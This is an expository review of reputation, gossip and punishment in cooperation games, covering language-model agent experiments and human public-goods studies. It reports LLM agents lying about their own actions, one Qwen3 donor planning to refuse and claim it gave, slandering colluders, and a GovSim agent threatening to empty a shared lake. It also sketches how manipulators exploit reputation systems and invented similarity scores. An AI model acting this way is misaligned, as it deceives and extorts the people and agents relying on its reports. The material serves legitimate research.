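The benefit of gossip varied across other games. Even with gossip, Llama agents cooperated only 17% of the time when both partners chose at the same time whether to help each other. In a market with six buyers and six sellers, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner sellers supplied high quality 99% of the time when buyers could post reviews, compared with 11% when they couldn't.

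A 1 or 0 worked about as well as words for half of the models, provided the agents agreed on its meaning. Without that agreement, o4-mini's cooperation dropped to 20%, and its donors reasoned that a signal with no agreed meaning couldn't hurt them.

### Defectors, colluders and liars

Zhu and colleagues next added a greedy agent that always refused to help and never sent messages. The others helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated, so a defector still gains something before the group reacts. A defector that everyone kept helping would collect 20 units over its four turns as recipient, more than the 16 an honest member earns in a fully cooperative group. If everyone stopped helping it after its first reported refusal, it would get at most 5.

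In another test, two colluders always refused, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the honest agents compared the accusations with other reports and their own experience, and so still earned more on average than the colluders. The test is better evidence about slander than about mutual praise, because under the game's usual rules each pair meets once and only the recipient reports. Two colluders among nine agents could therefore publish seven false accusations but only one false compliment.

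Some agents published falsehoods without being told to. A Gemini recipient thanked Jack for cooperating when he had just refused to, and a Qwen3 recipient condemned a donor who had given. Cooperation continued in many runs despite such errors.

Self-reports did more damage. Zhu and colleagues conclude that cooperation holds up for most models when donors can lie about themselves, but it collapsed for three of the eight. Llama's cooperation fell from 94% to 15%, and its donors described their own actions truthfully only 15% of the time. One Qwen3 donor planned to refuse and claim that it had given, reasoning that others might not know which of two conflicting reports to believe. Every Qwen3 donor refused, so they all earned nothing, though a single liar among trusting agents might have done better.

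### How a manipulator attacks reputation

In ALIGN's game, a recipient never meets the donor again, so it gains nothing by telling the truth about the donor and loses nothing by lying. Even a tiny grudge or bribe can be enough to make it lie. A group can protect its members from false reports by acting only when two different accusers report the same member, but every member can then refuse to help once without consequences. If everyone did so, a quarter of all help in the game would disappear. The group could instead ignore accusers who have bad reputations, but this would give a manipulator a reason to discredit its victims before they report it.

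A slanderer can do harm even if nobody believes its reports. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, describe two earlier studies in which players could fake their own reputation or misrepresent that of others. Players tended to ignore outside information as it became unreliable. Partners who meet repeatedly can then rely on their own experience. Agents in the donation game have no such experience, so a manipulator that floods the log with contradictory reports returns the group to private monitoring, under which nobody gives.

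Colluding members can inflate each other's reputations more easily when the same partners can rate each other repeatedly. Counting each pair only once limits this, but it also gives little credit to two honest members who deal mostly with each other. Giving more weight to praise from members with good reputations also helps, but colluders who already have good reputations can still promote one another.

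A more patient manipulator behaves well until the stakes are high. With a discount factor of 0.9, a good reputation in the donation game is worth about 19.4 units in future gains, so an agent that has always given will refuse the first request to give up 20 units. Nothing in its record would warn the group. Limiting each transaction to less than the value of a good reputation removes the temptation, but it also rules out large deals that would benefit everyone. The group can also give large favours more weight than small ones, so that a member can't build a good record from small favours alone.

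A milder form of free-riding on a good reputation emerged in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations. When players could consider their own score and everyone knew all the scores, the most common strategy was to give only while one's own score was below 1. Players in that population helped in 55% of interactions.

Finally, an agent can escape a bad reputation by changing its name. If the group helps newcomers, an agent that refuses to help every time and returns under a new name collects 5 every two rounds, compared with 4 for an honest member. A group might be vulnerable to this because, in Nowak and Sigmund's model, among players who refuse to help known defectors, those who give strangers the benefit of the doubt do best. However, nobody in that model can change identity.

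The obvious defence is to help only members who have already helped others under their current name. The name-changer then has to give 1 for every 5 it receives, and earns 4 over four rounds, compared with 8 for an honest member. But an honest newcomer who starts as a recipient misses out on 5 while the donor saves 1, so the group is 4 worse off. The founding members also need an exemption, since nobody has a record at the start.

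Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick argued in "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" (2001) that while new names are free, newcomers have to earn trust, and a group can't avoid some loss from distrusting them. An entry fee makes new names expensive, but it also keeps out honest agents who can't afford it. A group can avoid both problems if an authority it trusts issues each member a single identity that the member can't replace.

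### Learning to cooperate without language

ALIGN's models had learned from human writing what praise and blame mean. Lin and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn to use a reputation system without that background. Their learner is a pair of small neural networks that start out random. One decides how much to give, and the other rates donors with a number between 0 and 1 that has no preset meaning. The learner models the other agents from their public behaviour and uses those models to calculate how changing its gifts or ratings would eventually affect its payoff.

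In the main test, the learner faced one agent that never gave and one that gave more when its own reputation and its partner's were high. The learner reached 99% of the payoff available under full cooperation, partly because it had learned to use ratings to raise the second agent's reputation, which made that agent give more. Agents trained with two standard trial-and-error methods ended up giving almost nothing to anyone.

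When each pair met only once, as in the donation game, the payoff fell to 79%. The learner still considered its partners' reputations when giving, but it now sent the same rating whatever they did. This fits the theory, since an agent that won't meet a donor again has little to gain from rating it accurately.

Only one agent learned in these tests, while the others followed fixed rules. The tests therefore show that an agent can adapt to an existing reputation system, but not whether a group of learning agents could build one. Lin and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Nicolas Anastassacos and others, in which cooperation did not emerge from scratch unless the researchers added an extra reward or agents with fixed strategies.

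ALIGN's agents kept writing informative messages even though they had nothing to gain from it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this cooperation may rest partly on social habits the models picked up in training. If later training made agents better at pursuing their own payoff, they might stop reporting accurately, as Lin and colleagues' learner did.

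## Punishment in experiments with human groups

ALIGN's agents could sanction an exploiter only by refusing to help it, which let them keep what they would have given. A fine is a stronger sanction, but somebody has to pay to impose it. To study who is willing to pay, economists have mainly used the public goods game, in which members pay into a common fund and share what it yields. A free-rider who gives too little to the fund gains from other people's restraint, as does one who takes too much from the fishery.

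### One round with a punishment stage

In the version used in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), each of four members receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into the fund. Every token in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to each member, including those who gave nothing, so a contributed token is worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it. Each member earns 32 tokens if all four give everything and keeps 20 if nobody gives.

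Suppose three members give 20 tokens each and the fourth gives nothing. The fund pays 24 to everyone, so the free-rider has 44 and the others have 24. Members then see what each one gave and can assign penalty points. A point costs the punisher 1 token and takes 3 from the target. If one cooperator assigns five points, the free-rider drops to 29, which is less than the 32 that contributing would have earned. The punisher ends the round with 19, while the two cooperators who assigned no points keep 24.

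If the fine makes the free-rider contribute fully in the next round, each of the other three earns 32 instead of 24. The punisher paid 5 and gains 8, so punishing can be profitable in a group that meets again. But the two bystanders each gain 8 without paying, which is the second-order free-rider problem again. If the group never meets again, the punisher gets nothing back for the 5 tokens. A purely selfish player would therefore never punish, and free-riders who knew this would contribute nothing. When everyone knows which round is the last, the same backward reasoning as in the donation game extends this prediction to every round.

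Fines are also expensive for the group. The five points destroy 20 tokens, 5 from the punisher and 15 from the target, while the free-rider's reform adds only 12 tokens a round to the group's earnings, so the reform has to last two rounds before the group is better off. In general, each point destroys 4 tokens and each extra token contributed creates 0.6, so a point must bring in about 7 extra tokens of contributions to pay for itself.

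### Fehr and Gächter's experiment

People punish far more than selfish players would. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students in Zurich play ten rounds with fines and ten without. The fund worked as above, but each punishment point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token and two points cost 2. The cost then rose faster, reaching 30 tokens for ten points.

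The experimenters kept some groups together for all ten rounds and reshuffled the others after every round. Even in the fixed groups, the screen listed the other members' contributions in random order, so nobody could track one person from round to round. The table shows the average contribution out of 20.

| | All rounds, no fines | All rounds, fines | Last round, no fines | Last round, fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
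| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Reshuffled groups | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the last round with fines, 82.5% of the people in fixed groups gave everything they had, even though punishers could no longer profit from fining anyone. Contributions rose as soon as fines became possible, before anyone had imposed one, so part of the effect came from the threat alone. Punishers also targeted low contributors. In fixed groups, a member who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average and lost about two thirds of that round's earnings.

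Anger helps to explain why people paid to punish strangers. Fehr and Gächter (1999), a longer version of the same paper, reports that free-riding provoked strong negative emotions in cooperators, which grew with the size of the shortfall in contributions. People's willingness to punish at a loss gives free-riders good reason to fear punishment.

It is less clear that being fined made members contribute more. In fixed groups, 89% of fines on members who had contributed less than the maximum were followed by a higher contribution in the next round. But Raihani and Bshary (2019) point out in their review, *Punishment*, that many people match what others give. Several later studies that allowed for this found that a fine had no additional effect on the person who received it.

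The benefits of fines also took time to appear. Fixed groups earned less with fines than without them for the first three rounds, and reshuffled groups earned more with them only in the last two of the ten rounds. By the end, the gain was about 20% in fixed groups and 10% in reshuffled ones. If a lake collapses after five rounds, as in the GovSim runs with an uncooperative GPT-4.1-mini agent, the group would have little time to recover the early losses.

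### Talking and fining in a shared resource

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) studied groups sharing a resource that they could overuse, much like a fishery. Members of some groups could only talk to each other, members of others could only fine each other, and members of the rest could do both.

Groups that could neither talk nor fine each other earned about 21% of the most the resource could yield. A single conversation raised this to 55%, and repeated conversations to 73%. Fines without conversation raised it to only 37%, and subtracting the fees and fines left 9%, less than groups earned with no power to punish. Groups that talked once and then chose to adopt a system of fines did best. They reached 93%, and kept 90% after fees and fines because they seldom needed to fine anyone.

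That last comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of fines, since groups that chose them may already have been more determined to cooperate. Fines alone probably did poorly because people who can't talk have no way to agree on how much use of the resource is too much, so one member's punishment may look like an unprovoked attack to another. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom stresses that even non-binding talk reduced overuse, contrary to what game theory predicts. In a later experiment with a more complex resource, the improvement lasted even after the participants could no longer communicate.

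The success of communication in these experiments is only partly reassuring for a group facing a manipulator, because the participants were all in the same position and none had been told to deceive the others. GovSim's agents could also talk, and they still lost the lake to a determined exploiter.

### Fines against cooperators

Members can also fine people who contribute. Herrmann and colleagues ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, keeping each group of four together for ten rounds with fines and ten without. The table gives average contributions in seven of the cities.

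| City | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

People fined free-riders about as harshly in every city, but the cities differed greatly in antisocial punishment, which Herrmann and colleagues define as fining someone who gave as much as the punisher or more. People contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). Fines raised contributions in 11 cities and made no statistically significant difference in the other five.

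In some places, fines made groups poorer. Each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's earnings, so the average member in Athens earned 23.8 tokens a round without fines and 23.4 with them, before subtracting fees and fines. In Muscat, the fund produced almost the same amount with or without fines, so nearly everything members spent on punishment was a loss. In Boston, the extra contributions made with fines were worth 5.2 tokens a round per member, enough to cover 1.3 penalty points each.

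Revenge is the most likely motive. People who received more punishment points in one round assigned more to cooperators in the next. They couldn't see who had fined them, but a free-rider can guess that the punishers are among the high contributors. Some people may also resent those who make them look selfish. The definition also covers some well-meant fines, because a member who gave 8 and fines another who gave 10 might be trying to raise both contributions.

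Antisocial punishment was stronger in countries where people more readily excuse tax evasion and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law is weaker. Sixteen groups of students are too few to separate one social cause from another. But the result suggests that giving everyone the power to fine isn't enough to stop an exploiter, who can also fine whoever resists first.

### When the target can hit back

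Most of these experiments hid the punishers' identities. In an experiment the economist Nikos Nikiforakis published in 2008, members learned who had fined them and could spend tokens to punish those people in return. Cooperators became less willing to fine free-riders, cooperation broke down, and these groups earned less than groups without fines.

The worked round shows why a lone punisher gives up. After receiving five punishment points, the free-rider has 29 tokens and spends 5 of them to take 15 from the punisher, who is left with 4. Punishing has now cost the punisher 20 tokens instead of 5. To recover that, the punisher would need the free-rider to contribute everything for three rounds, each worth 8 tokens to the punisher, which is unlikely from someone who has just retaliated.

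The calculation changes when cooperators punish together. If all three assign two points each, the free-rider loses 18 tokens. Suppose it again spends 5 tokens on revenge and picks one of the three at random. Each cooperator pays 2 tokens for the fine and faces a one-in-three chance of losing 15, an average cost of 7. That is just below the 8 tokens each would gain if the free-rider reformed for one round. Retaliation can still do harm, but the free-rider no longer has a single known opponent to target.

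### Rules for punishing together

In 2009, Marco Casari and Luigi Luini tested a rule under which a fine took effect only if at least two members asked for it. Groups cooperated more under this rule than when each member could impose a fine alone.

One likely reason is that a member with a grudge can no longer fine someone alone. Suppose that each of the three other members independently asks to fine a free-rider with probability 0.6 and a cooperator with probability 0.1. If one request is enough, the free-rider is fined 94% of the time and the cooperator 27%. If the rule requires two, these figures fall to 65% and 3%. The stricter rule therefore prevents about a third of the deserved fines and nine tenths of the undeserved ones. As with the two judges who flag manipulators, this works only if members decide independently. Two free-riders who agree to back each other's requests can still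 fine anyone they like. The rule also helps less where antisocial punishment is common. If each member asks to fine a cooperator with probability 0.4, the cooperator is still fined 35% of the time.

Groups can also restrict who may be punished. In 2009 Arhan Ertan, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman let groups vote on whether to allow fines against members whose contributions were below, near or above the average. No group ever voted to allow fines against high contributors. Most groups eventually allowed them only against low contributors, and those groups had high contributions and earnings. The participants were American students, though, and groups in Athens or Muscat might have voted differently.

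In 2005, Matthias Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman gave groups a harsher sanction by letting them vote to expel a member. Contributions rose to nearly 100%, and these groups earned more than groups that couldn't expel anyone. Expulsion avoids repeated fines and revenge, but it works only if the group can keep the expelled member away from the resource, as a fishing village would have to do by stopping an expelled boat from fishing.

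Most participants seem to see the value of sanctions once they have experienced them. Pedrazzini and colleagues cite an experiment by Özgür Gürerk and others in which participants could choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Almost all eventually moved to the group with sanctions, where cooperation and earnings were higher.

### Waiting for someone else to act

Often one punisher is enough, and the difficulty is settling who it will be. In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) studied this problem with a game in which one randomly chosen member of a group of four could steal half the money of each of the other three. Each victim then decided, without talking to the others, whether to pay to reclaim the money. One payment was enough to return every victim's money, so any additional payments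 were wasted.

Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma when reclaiming costs less than the loss. Suppose there are three victims and the cost is half the loss. A victim is indifferent between paying and waiting if the chance that both others wait is one half, which happens when each waits with probability 0.707. The chance that all three wait is then 0.707³, or 35%. With ten victims, the chance that nobody acts rises to 46%, because each relies more on the others.

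In half of the conditions, one victim could reclaim the money slightly more cheaply than the other two. The groups changed every round. In the second half of the experiment, a thief also paid a penalty if anyone reclaimed the money, and the last column shows the share of members who stole in that half.

| Cost of reclaiming | Victims' costs | At least one victim acted | Exactly one acted | Theft with a penalty |
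|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the loss | Equal | 73% | 50% | 39% |
| Below the loss | One lower | 81% | 66% | 21% |
| Above the loss | Equal | 44% | 35% | 63% |
| Above the loss | One lower | 60% | 53% | 41% |

When one victim could punish at a slightly lower cost than the others, that victim became the obvious person to do it, and theft fell by roughly half when punishing was also profitable. The strongest victim often punished even at a loss. Diekmann and Przepiorka suggest that central authorities may have begun this way. Relying on one punisher is an easy way to solve the coordination problem, but it also lets an exploiter know exactly whom to bribe or intimidate.

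When nobody stands out, many people will punish a peer only if someone else does so too. Lucas Molleman and colleagues reported in 2019 that this was the most common preference in two experiments with 4,320 participants in total. It was especially common among people who were reluctant to punish first. People with this preference turn punishment into a stag hunt, and the formal model of punishment by quorum starts from a similar conditional strategy.

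People can become more willing to punish misconduct when they learn that others disapprove of it. In *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions*, Konishi, Oe and colleagues (2017) gave 102 students short accounts of misconduct. Some accounts came with a note that most earlier participants had judged the act extremely bad, and others with a note that most had judged it not terribly bad. Students who read the harsher verdict felt more outrage and were more willing to impose a fine. The effects were small and the fines were hypothetical, but the results suggest that an exploiter can weaken resistance just by keeping its victims from learning that the others disapprove too.

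### Is costly punishment a laboratory artefact?

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that these experiments show much less about everyday cooperation than many researchers had assumed. They show that people will pay to punish when an experimenter gives them a cheap and safe way to do it, but not that such punishment holds real groups together. In the small societies that anthropologists have described, Guala found little sign of individuals punishing free-riders at a real sacrifice to themselves. People there gossip, ridicule offenders, avoid them or drive them out, all of which require little sacrifice from each person.

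Raihani and Bshary conclude that people outside the laboratory often pass up opportunities to punish, and that members of small-scale societies punish less than Western students even in the same games. Laboratory participants who are angry at a free-rider usually have only one way to respond, whereas in daily life they could withhold a favour or leave the group. Konishi and colleagues asked 687 Japanese citizens to recall a recent wrong they had witnessed but not suffered directly. Many of those who had intervened had done something other than costly punishment, such as calling the police, and they rated restoring fairness as a stronger motive than punishing the offender.

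The economist Samuel Bowles, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and two colleagues replied that the experiments are meant to reveal motives, not to serve as miniature societies, and that people act on those motives in whatever ways their society allows. They also disputed Guala's reading of the field evidence, arguing that disciplining defectors in small societies often requires sacrifice and that people do it together. Sarah Mathew and Boyd had found an example among the Turkana, herders in East Africa who raid other groups for cattle. Several hundred warriors may join a raid, and no central authority makes them fight. When a man deserts or shows cowardice, the community may fine him or beat him collectively.

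The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because neither has many examples of one person regularly paying to punish on everyone's behalf. The Turkana case supports Bowles and Boyd on cost, but it also shows a community punishing after it has reached a judgement, which the standard public goods game does not allow. Experiments that require two requests or a vote before punishment probably predict whether real victims will resist an exploiter better than experiments in which each member fines alone.

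### Monitoring and sanctions in real commons

Ostrom's field studies describe how lasting commons made it worthwhile for somebody to watch for rule-breakers and punish them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she reports that the official who fined villagers in Törbel for grazing too many cows could keep half of each fine. He earned money by enforcing the rule, which removed his second-order free-rider problem. This also gave him a motive to invent offences, but it is easy to check how many cows a villager is grazing.

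Other communities arranged the work so that monitoring took almost no effort. Where farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, the next farmer in line is already waiting at the gate and will notice if the current one takes too long. Each farmer therefore watches the person most tempted to cheat, at the time when cheating would hurt the watcher most. Cheating is much easier to detect here than in the fishery, where a small excess by one boat is spread over all the others.

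Monitoring and compliance support each other. Pedrazzini and colleagues explain that, under Ostrom's principles, following the rules is a member's best strategy as long as others follow them too, so each member has an interest in checking that the others comply. Graduated sanctions support this monitoring because even a small first fine shows the offender that someone is watching. Ostrom's successful commons also had easy ways to settle disputes, where an accused member could explain what had happened. The public goods experiments gave members no such chance, and a member who was fined unjustly could respond only by contributing less or by fining someone else.

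It is hard to tell how much the sanctions contributed, because communities that last for centuries may have had more trust or better land to begin with, and they adopted several of Ostrom's principles at once. Members also usually had a say in making the rules and could replace abusive officials.

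## A model of punishment that waits for enough participants

The communities Ostrom studied had decided in advance who would punish and when. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models how joint punishment could start in a population where nobody punishes yet. In the model, individuals inherit a strategy, and strategies that earn more than average become more common. The same reasoning applies to agents that copy whoever does well.

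### Why lone punishers die out

In earlier models, a punisher fined every defector in its group, whatever the other members did. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2012) analyzes a standard version with groups of five. Each player puts 1 or nothing into a pool, which is tripled and split equally among all five. A punisher contributes 1 and also pays 0.03 per defector to fine each one 0.5.

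A single punisher among four defectors gets back 0.6 of its own contribution and spends 0.12 on fines, so it ends the round at −0.52. Each of the four defectors still earns 0.1, because it receives 0.6 from the pool and is fined 0.5. Nearly all other defectors are in groups without a punisher, where they earn 0. The punisher's strategy therefore disappears. With these numbers, punishers do better than defectors only once they make up about a quarter of the population.

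A population of punishers can also become vulnerable to defectors. Cooperators who never punish, known as second-order free-riders, earn as much as punishers when there are no defectors and more when one appears. Each defector that appears therefore slightly increases the free-riders' share of the population. When punishers fall below 20% of the contributors, defectors can invade and take over.

### Signalling, cooperating and punishing

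Boyd and colleagues let punishers count each other before they act. Groups of 18 form at random from a large population and stay together for 25 periods on average. The first period has three stages:

1. Members who are willing to punish can signal this, at a cost q of 0.015.
2. Everyone cooperates or defects. Cooperating costs 0.01 and produces a benefit of 0.02, which all 18 members share equally. A cooperator gets back only 0.0011 of that, so without punishment it would do better to defect.
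3. Punishers can jointly take 0.015 from each defector, which is more than the defector saved.

A punisher cooperates and punishes defectors if at least a threshold number, t, of other members have signalled. Otherwise it defects and punishes nobody. Counting the punisher itself, the quorum is t + 1. Nonpunishers never signal, and they defect until a quorum punishes them, and then they cooperate. Later periods have no signalling stage, and punishers continue to cooperate and punish defectors as long as at least t others punished the last time somebody defected. Members who intend to cooperate fail to do so 10% of the time, so punishment is still needed when everyone intends to cooperate.

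When m members punish one defector, each of them loses k/mᵃ. The exponent a determines how quickly that loss shrinks as more members punish. The table uses the paper's k of 0.015.

| Punishers | Cost to each, a = 2 | Total, a = 2 | Cost to each, a = 1 | Total, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0150 | 0.0150 | 0.0150 | 0.0150 |
| 2 | 0.0038 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | 0.0150 |
| 6 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0150 |
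| 12 | 0.0001 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 0.0150 |

With a = 1, punishers only split a fixed total loss. Boyd and colleagues set a to 2, so the total loss shrinks as more members join. They reason that a badly outnumbered target is unlikely to hurt any of its punishers.

Punishing alone would leave an agent worse off in this model. A lone punisher facing 17 defectors would lose 17 × 0.015 = 0.255 in the first period, and even perfect cooperation in the remaining 24 periods would gain it only 0.24.

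### When one more punisher makes the difference

For a quorum of six, the table compares what a member would earn as a punisher and as a nonpunisher in the same group, calculated from the paper's values.

| Other punishers in the group | Gain from being a punisher |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | −0.015 |
| 5 | +0.138 |
| 6 | −0.026 |
| 12 | −0.014 |

With four or fewer other punishers, the member signals at a loss and gets nothing in return. With exactly five, all 18 members cooperate for most of the group's life if this member joins, and defect in every period otherwise. With six or more, the group would have cooperated anyway, so the member bears the losses from signaling and its share of the punishing without changing the outcome. It recovers a little because nonpunishers are fined in the first period.

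A punisher therefore gains only in groups with exactly t + 1 punishers, and whether its strategy spreads depends on how often it is in such a group. If a share f of the population are punishers, the chance that exactly 5 of a punisher's 17 companions are also punishers is 6188 × f⁵ × (1 − f)¹². That is about 0.1% when f is 5%, 21% when f is 30%, and below 1% when f is 60%. The gain of 0.138 is large compared with the losses in other groups, so a punisher breaks even if roughly one in nine of its groups has exactly t + 1 punishers.

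### Two stable outcomes and a tipping point

When punishers make up 5% of the population, they are almost never decisive, and they die out. The same calculation puts the tipping point at a little under a fifth. Above it, punishers spread until they reach about two fifths, where so many groups have more punishers than they need that their advantage is gone. A population can therefore settle with no punishers or with a lasting mixture of punishers and nonpunishers.

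In the mixture, punishers and nonpunishers earn the same on average, and both earn more than they would in a population without punishers. A higher quorum increases the share of punishers in the mixture but also raises the tipping point. With a quorum of three or fewer, no lasting mixture is possible with these values, because punishers lose too much even when punishment succeeds.

Boyd and colleagues use relatedness to explain how a population that starts with no punishers could reach the tipping point. They estimate that average relatedness within human foraging groups is about 0.07, so a rare punisher meets other punishers more often than chance would allow. If each companion of a rare punisher has a 7% chance of sharing its strategy, the punisher is decisive 8% of the time with a quorum of four, but only 0.4% of the time with a quorum of six.

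Even 8% is too little when cooperation produces only twice what it costs. When it produces four times its cost, Boyd and colleagues find that punishers with a quorum of two to four spread even when they are initially rare. They also spread in groups of 72, and with lower relatedness, if cooperation is somewhat more valuable still. The quorum doesn't then rise, because strategies with a higher quorum can't invade a population that uses a lower one, but groups with a quorum of four already achieve about two thirds of the gains available with higher ones.

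### Can similarity between AI agents replace relatedness?

Artificial agents in a group can be much more alike than foragers in a band, because many of the agents may run on the same model. If all 18 members were copies of one punisher, the group would have a quorum from the start. But when deciding what to do, each agent would still have to take into account that the others are copies of it.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether language models cooperate more with partners similar to themselves. They told nine models how similar their partner was, from 0% to 100%, and had them play a single prisoner's dilemma. Six models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, and less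 often at higher levels.

In games with more than two players, similarity had much less effect. Kundu and colleagues prove a bound that helps explain this. If agents expect each other to make the same change of strategy with probability b, then in equilibrium each may fall short of the best common outcome by up to 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the game's payoff range, where n is the number of players. At b = 0.95, the possible shortfall is 5% with two players and 58% with 18.

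These experiments measured cooperation, and agents that cooperate with similar agents might still be unwilling to punish together. Similarity is also a poor way to screen out a manipulator, which may run on the same model as its victims. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, so an exploiter might get them to cooperate by inventing a score.

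### Members who cooperate but leave the punishing to others

The quorum model also deals with the second-order free-rider problem. Boyd and colleagues add a "contingent cooperator", which never signals or punishes but cooperates from the first period if it sees a quorum. It does better than nonpunishers because it avoids the first fine, so it replaces them in the population. It doesn't replace the punishers, because as it spreads, more groups have just enough punishers to reach the quorum, which restores the advantage of punishing. The population settles with about the same share of punishers as before.

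The model permits second-order free-riding but limits it. Other models require punishing these free-riders too. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) models players who pay into a common punishment fund before they cooperate, which makes it easy to see who hasn't paid. The fund lasts only if it also punishes non-payers severely enough to stop them from prevailing.

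Another remedy is for an outside institution to reward members who punish. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) models an institution that rewards members for punishing or rewarding their peers. In the model, this raised both cooperation and total welfare, while subsidising ordinary cooperators had little effect. Free-riders can't drive the institution out because it doesn't compete with the players, but somebody has to fund it.

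Punishing those who are too soft on defectors can easily go too far. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) ran a tournament in which nine written strategies could read each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 decided what each strategy implied. In every pairing, one side could share a sum or keep it all. A strategy called "Cooperation coalition" refused to share with defectors or with anyone who subsidised them. Only one of the nine strategies never shared, yet the coalition strategy kept the whole sum against six of them. It still finished second, so its harshness did little harm to its own result, even when it punished cooperative strategies.

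### Are the signals honest?

A member could signal, benefit from the cooperation that follows, and leave the punishing to others. If five punishers and one such liar form a group with a quorum of six, each punisher counts five other signals and acts. The deception works only once, because in the next period each punisher remembers that only four others punished, and stops. Boyd and colleagues also make signalling reduce a member's payoff by more than a liar could gain in the first period.

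Rare punishers die out because they take that loss in group after group without ever finding a quorum. If agents could make a free and verifiable commitment to punish once five others had committed, a punisher in a group without a quorum would lose nothing, and the tipping point would disappear. Punishers would still spread very slowly at first, because they would seldom make the difference between a quorum and none.

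*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes a two-player version of this idea. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma commit to cooperate on condition that the other does, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. But the players have to reveal their commitment strategies or source code, which may be impractical. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that others may be unable to inspect all of an agent's code, and that someone can change the code after they inspect it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a user can also break an agent's commitment by shutting the agent down.

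Language-model agents can already negotiate binding deals in pairs. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), two agents agree on terms before they play, and either a program enforces the contract or a judge interprets the record of their conversation. Punishment by quorum would need a contract among at least enough agents to form the quorum, and a reliable way to establish that the target had defected.

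Verifiable commitments would also help an exploiter. Hammond and colleagues warn that such commitments make extortion possible. The agent in GovSim threatened to empty the lake if anyone objected, and its threat would have been far more frightening if it could have proved that it could not back down.

### Does the quorum punish the right member?

In Boyd and colleagues' model, everyone can see who defected, and punishers target only defectors. The punishers' total loss shrinks as more of them join in, which is harmless only while they target the right member. If six members wrongly agree on a culprit, they take 0.015 from an innocent member and lose 0.0025 in total, the same as if the accusation were true. An exploiter with five allies could punish an innocent member at the same small loss.

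Real punishers aren't always cooperators, either. Raihani and Bshary describe a one-round public goods experiment in which free-riders punished as much as cooperators did.

In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) tested what happens when groups can also organise to punish cooperators. Before a five-player public goods game, each player could fund an institution that fined defectors, one that fined contributors, both, or neither. Players could also sit the game out. When players had to choose whether to contribute without seeing which institutions existed, allowing institutions that fined contributors reduced cooperation by about 6%.

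Antisocial institutions never took hold when players could see them. Most of the time, 23% of players funded fines against defectors, and the rest contributed only if such fines were in place. One supporter was enough to set up this institution, and 73% of groups had it. When two supporters were required, the share of supporters rose to 43%, while the share of groups with the institution stayed almost the same, at 72%.

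This result is encouraging for groups whose members can see what their sanctions are for. But García and Traulsen assume that an institution does exactly what its supporters intended, and they leave out corruption. A manipulator doesn't need an antisocial institution if it can trick a well-meaning quorum into fining an honest member.

### Do costs fall when more members join?

Boyd and colleagues consider increasing returns crucial. With a = 1, the decisive sixth punisher would gain only 0.027 instead of 0.138, and a seventh would lose about 0.12, so a quorum of six could never become established. More generally, they find that punishment would become stable only at much higher frequencies of punishers.

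When the main danger of punishing is that the target will retaliate, having more punishers greatly reduces the burden on each. In most public goods experiments, however, a penalty point costs its buyer the same no matter how many others buy one. An AI agent's costs would likewise stay the same if it paid a fixed fee for each sanction or gave up a profitable trade by refusing to deal with the target.

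Having more punishers can also make punishment more effective instead of lowering its cost. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Baum and Richerson, 2025), groups of ten students played a public goods game in which the effect of punishment depended on how many members chose to punish. Each group passed on advice or experienced members to the next, and over these "generations" the groups learned to coordinate their punishment. In García and Traulsen's institutions, every supporter paid 0.7 regardless of how many there were, and each one added to the fine. Falling costs are therefore probably not the only way to make a quorum work.

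### Expelling the defector

A group may not need a quorum if whoever imposes the sanction gains enough to cover its cost. Sasaki and Uchida compare their costly punisher with an excluder, which contributes to the pool and expels defectors before the payout, also at a cost of 0.03 each. A lone excluder among four defectors expels all of them and keeps the entire tripled contribution of 3. It nets 1.88 after subtracting its contribution of 1 and the 0.12 cost of the expulsions, while the defectors get nothing. The costly punisher in the same position ended with −0.52.

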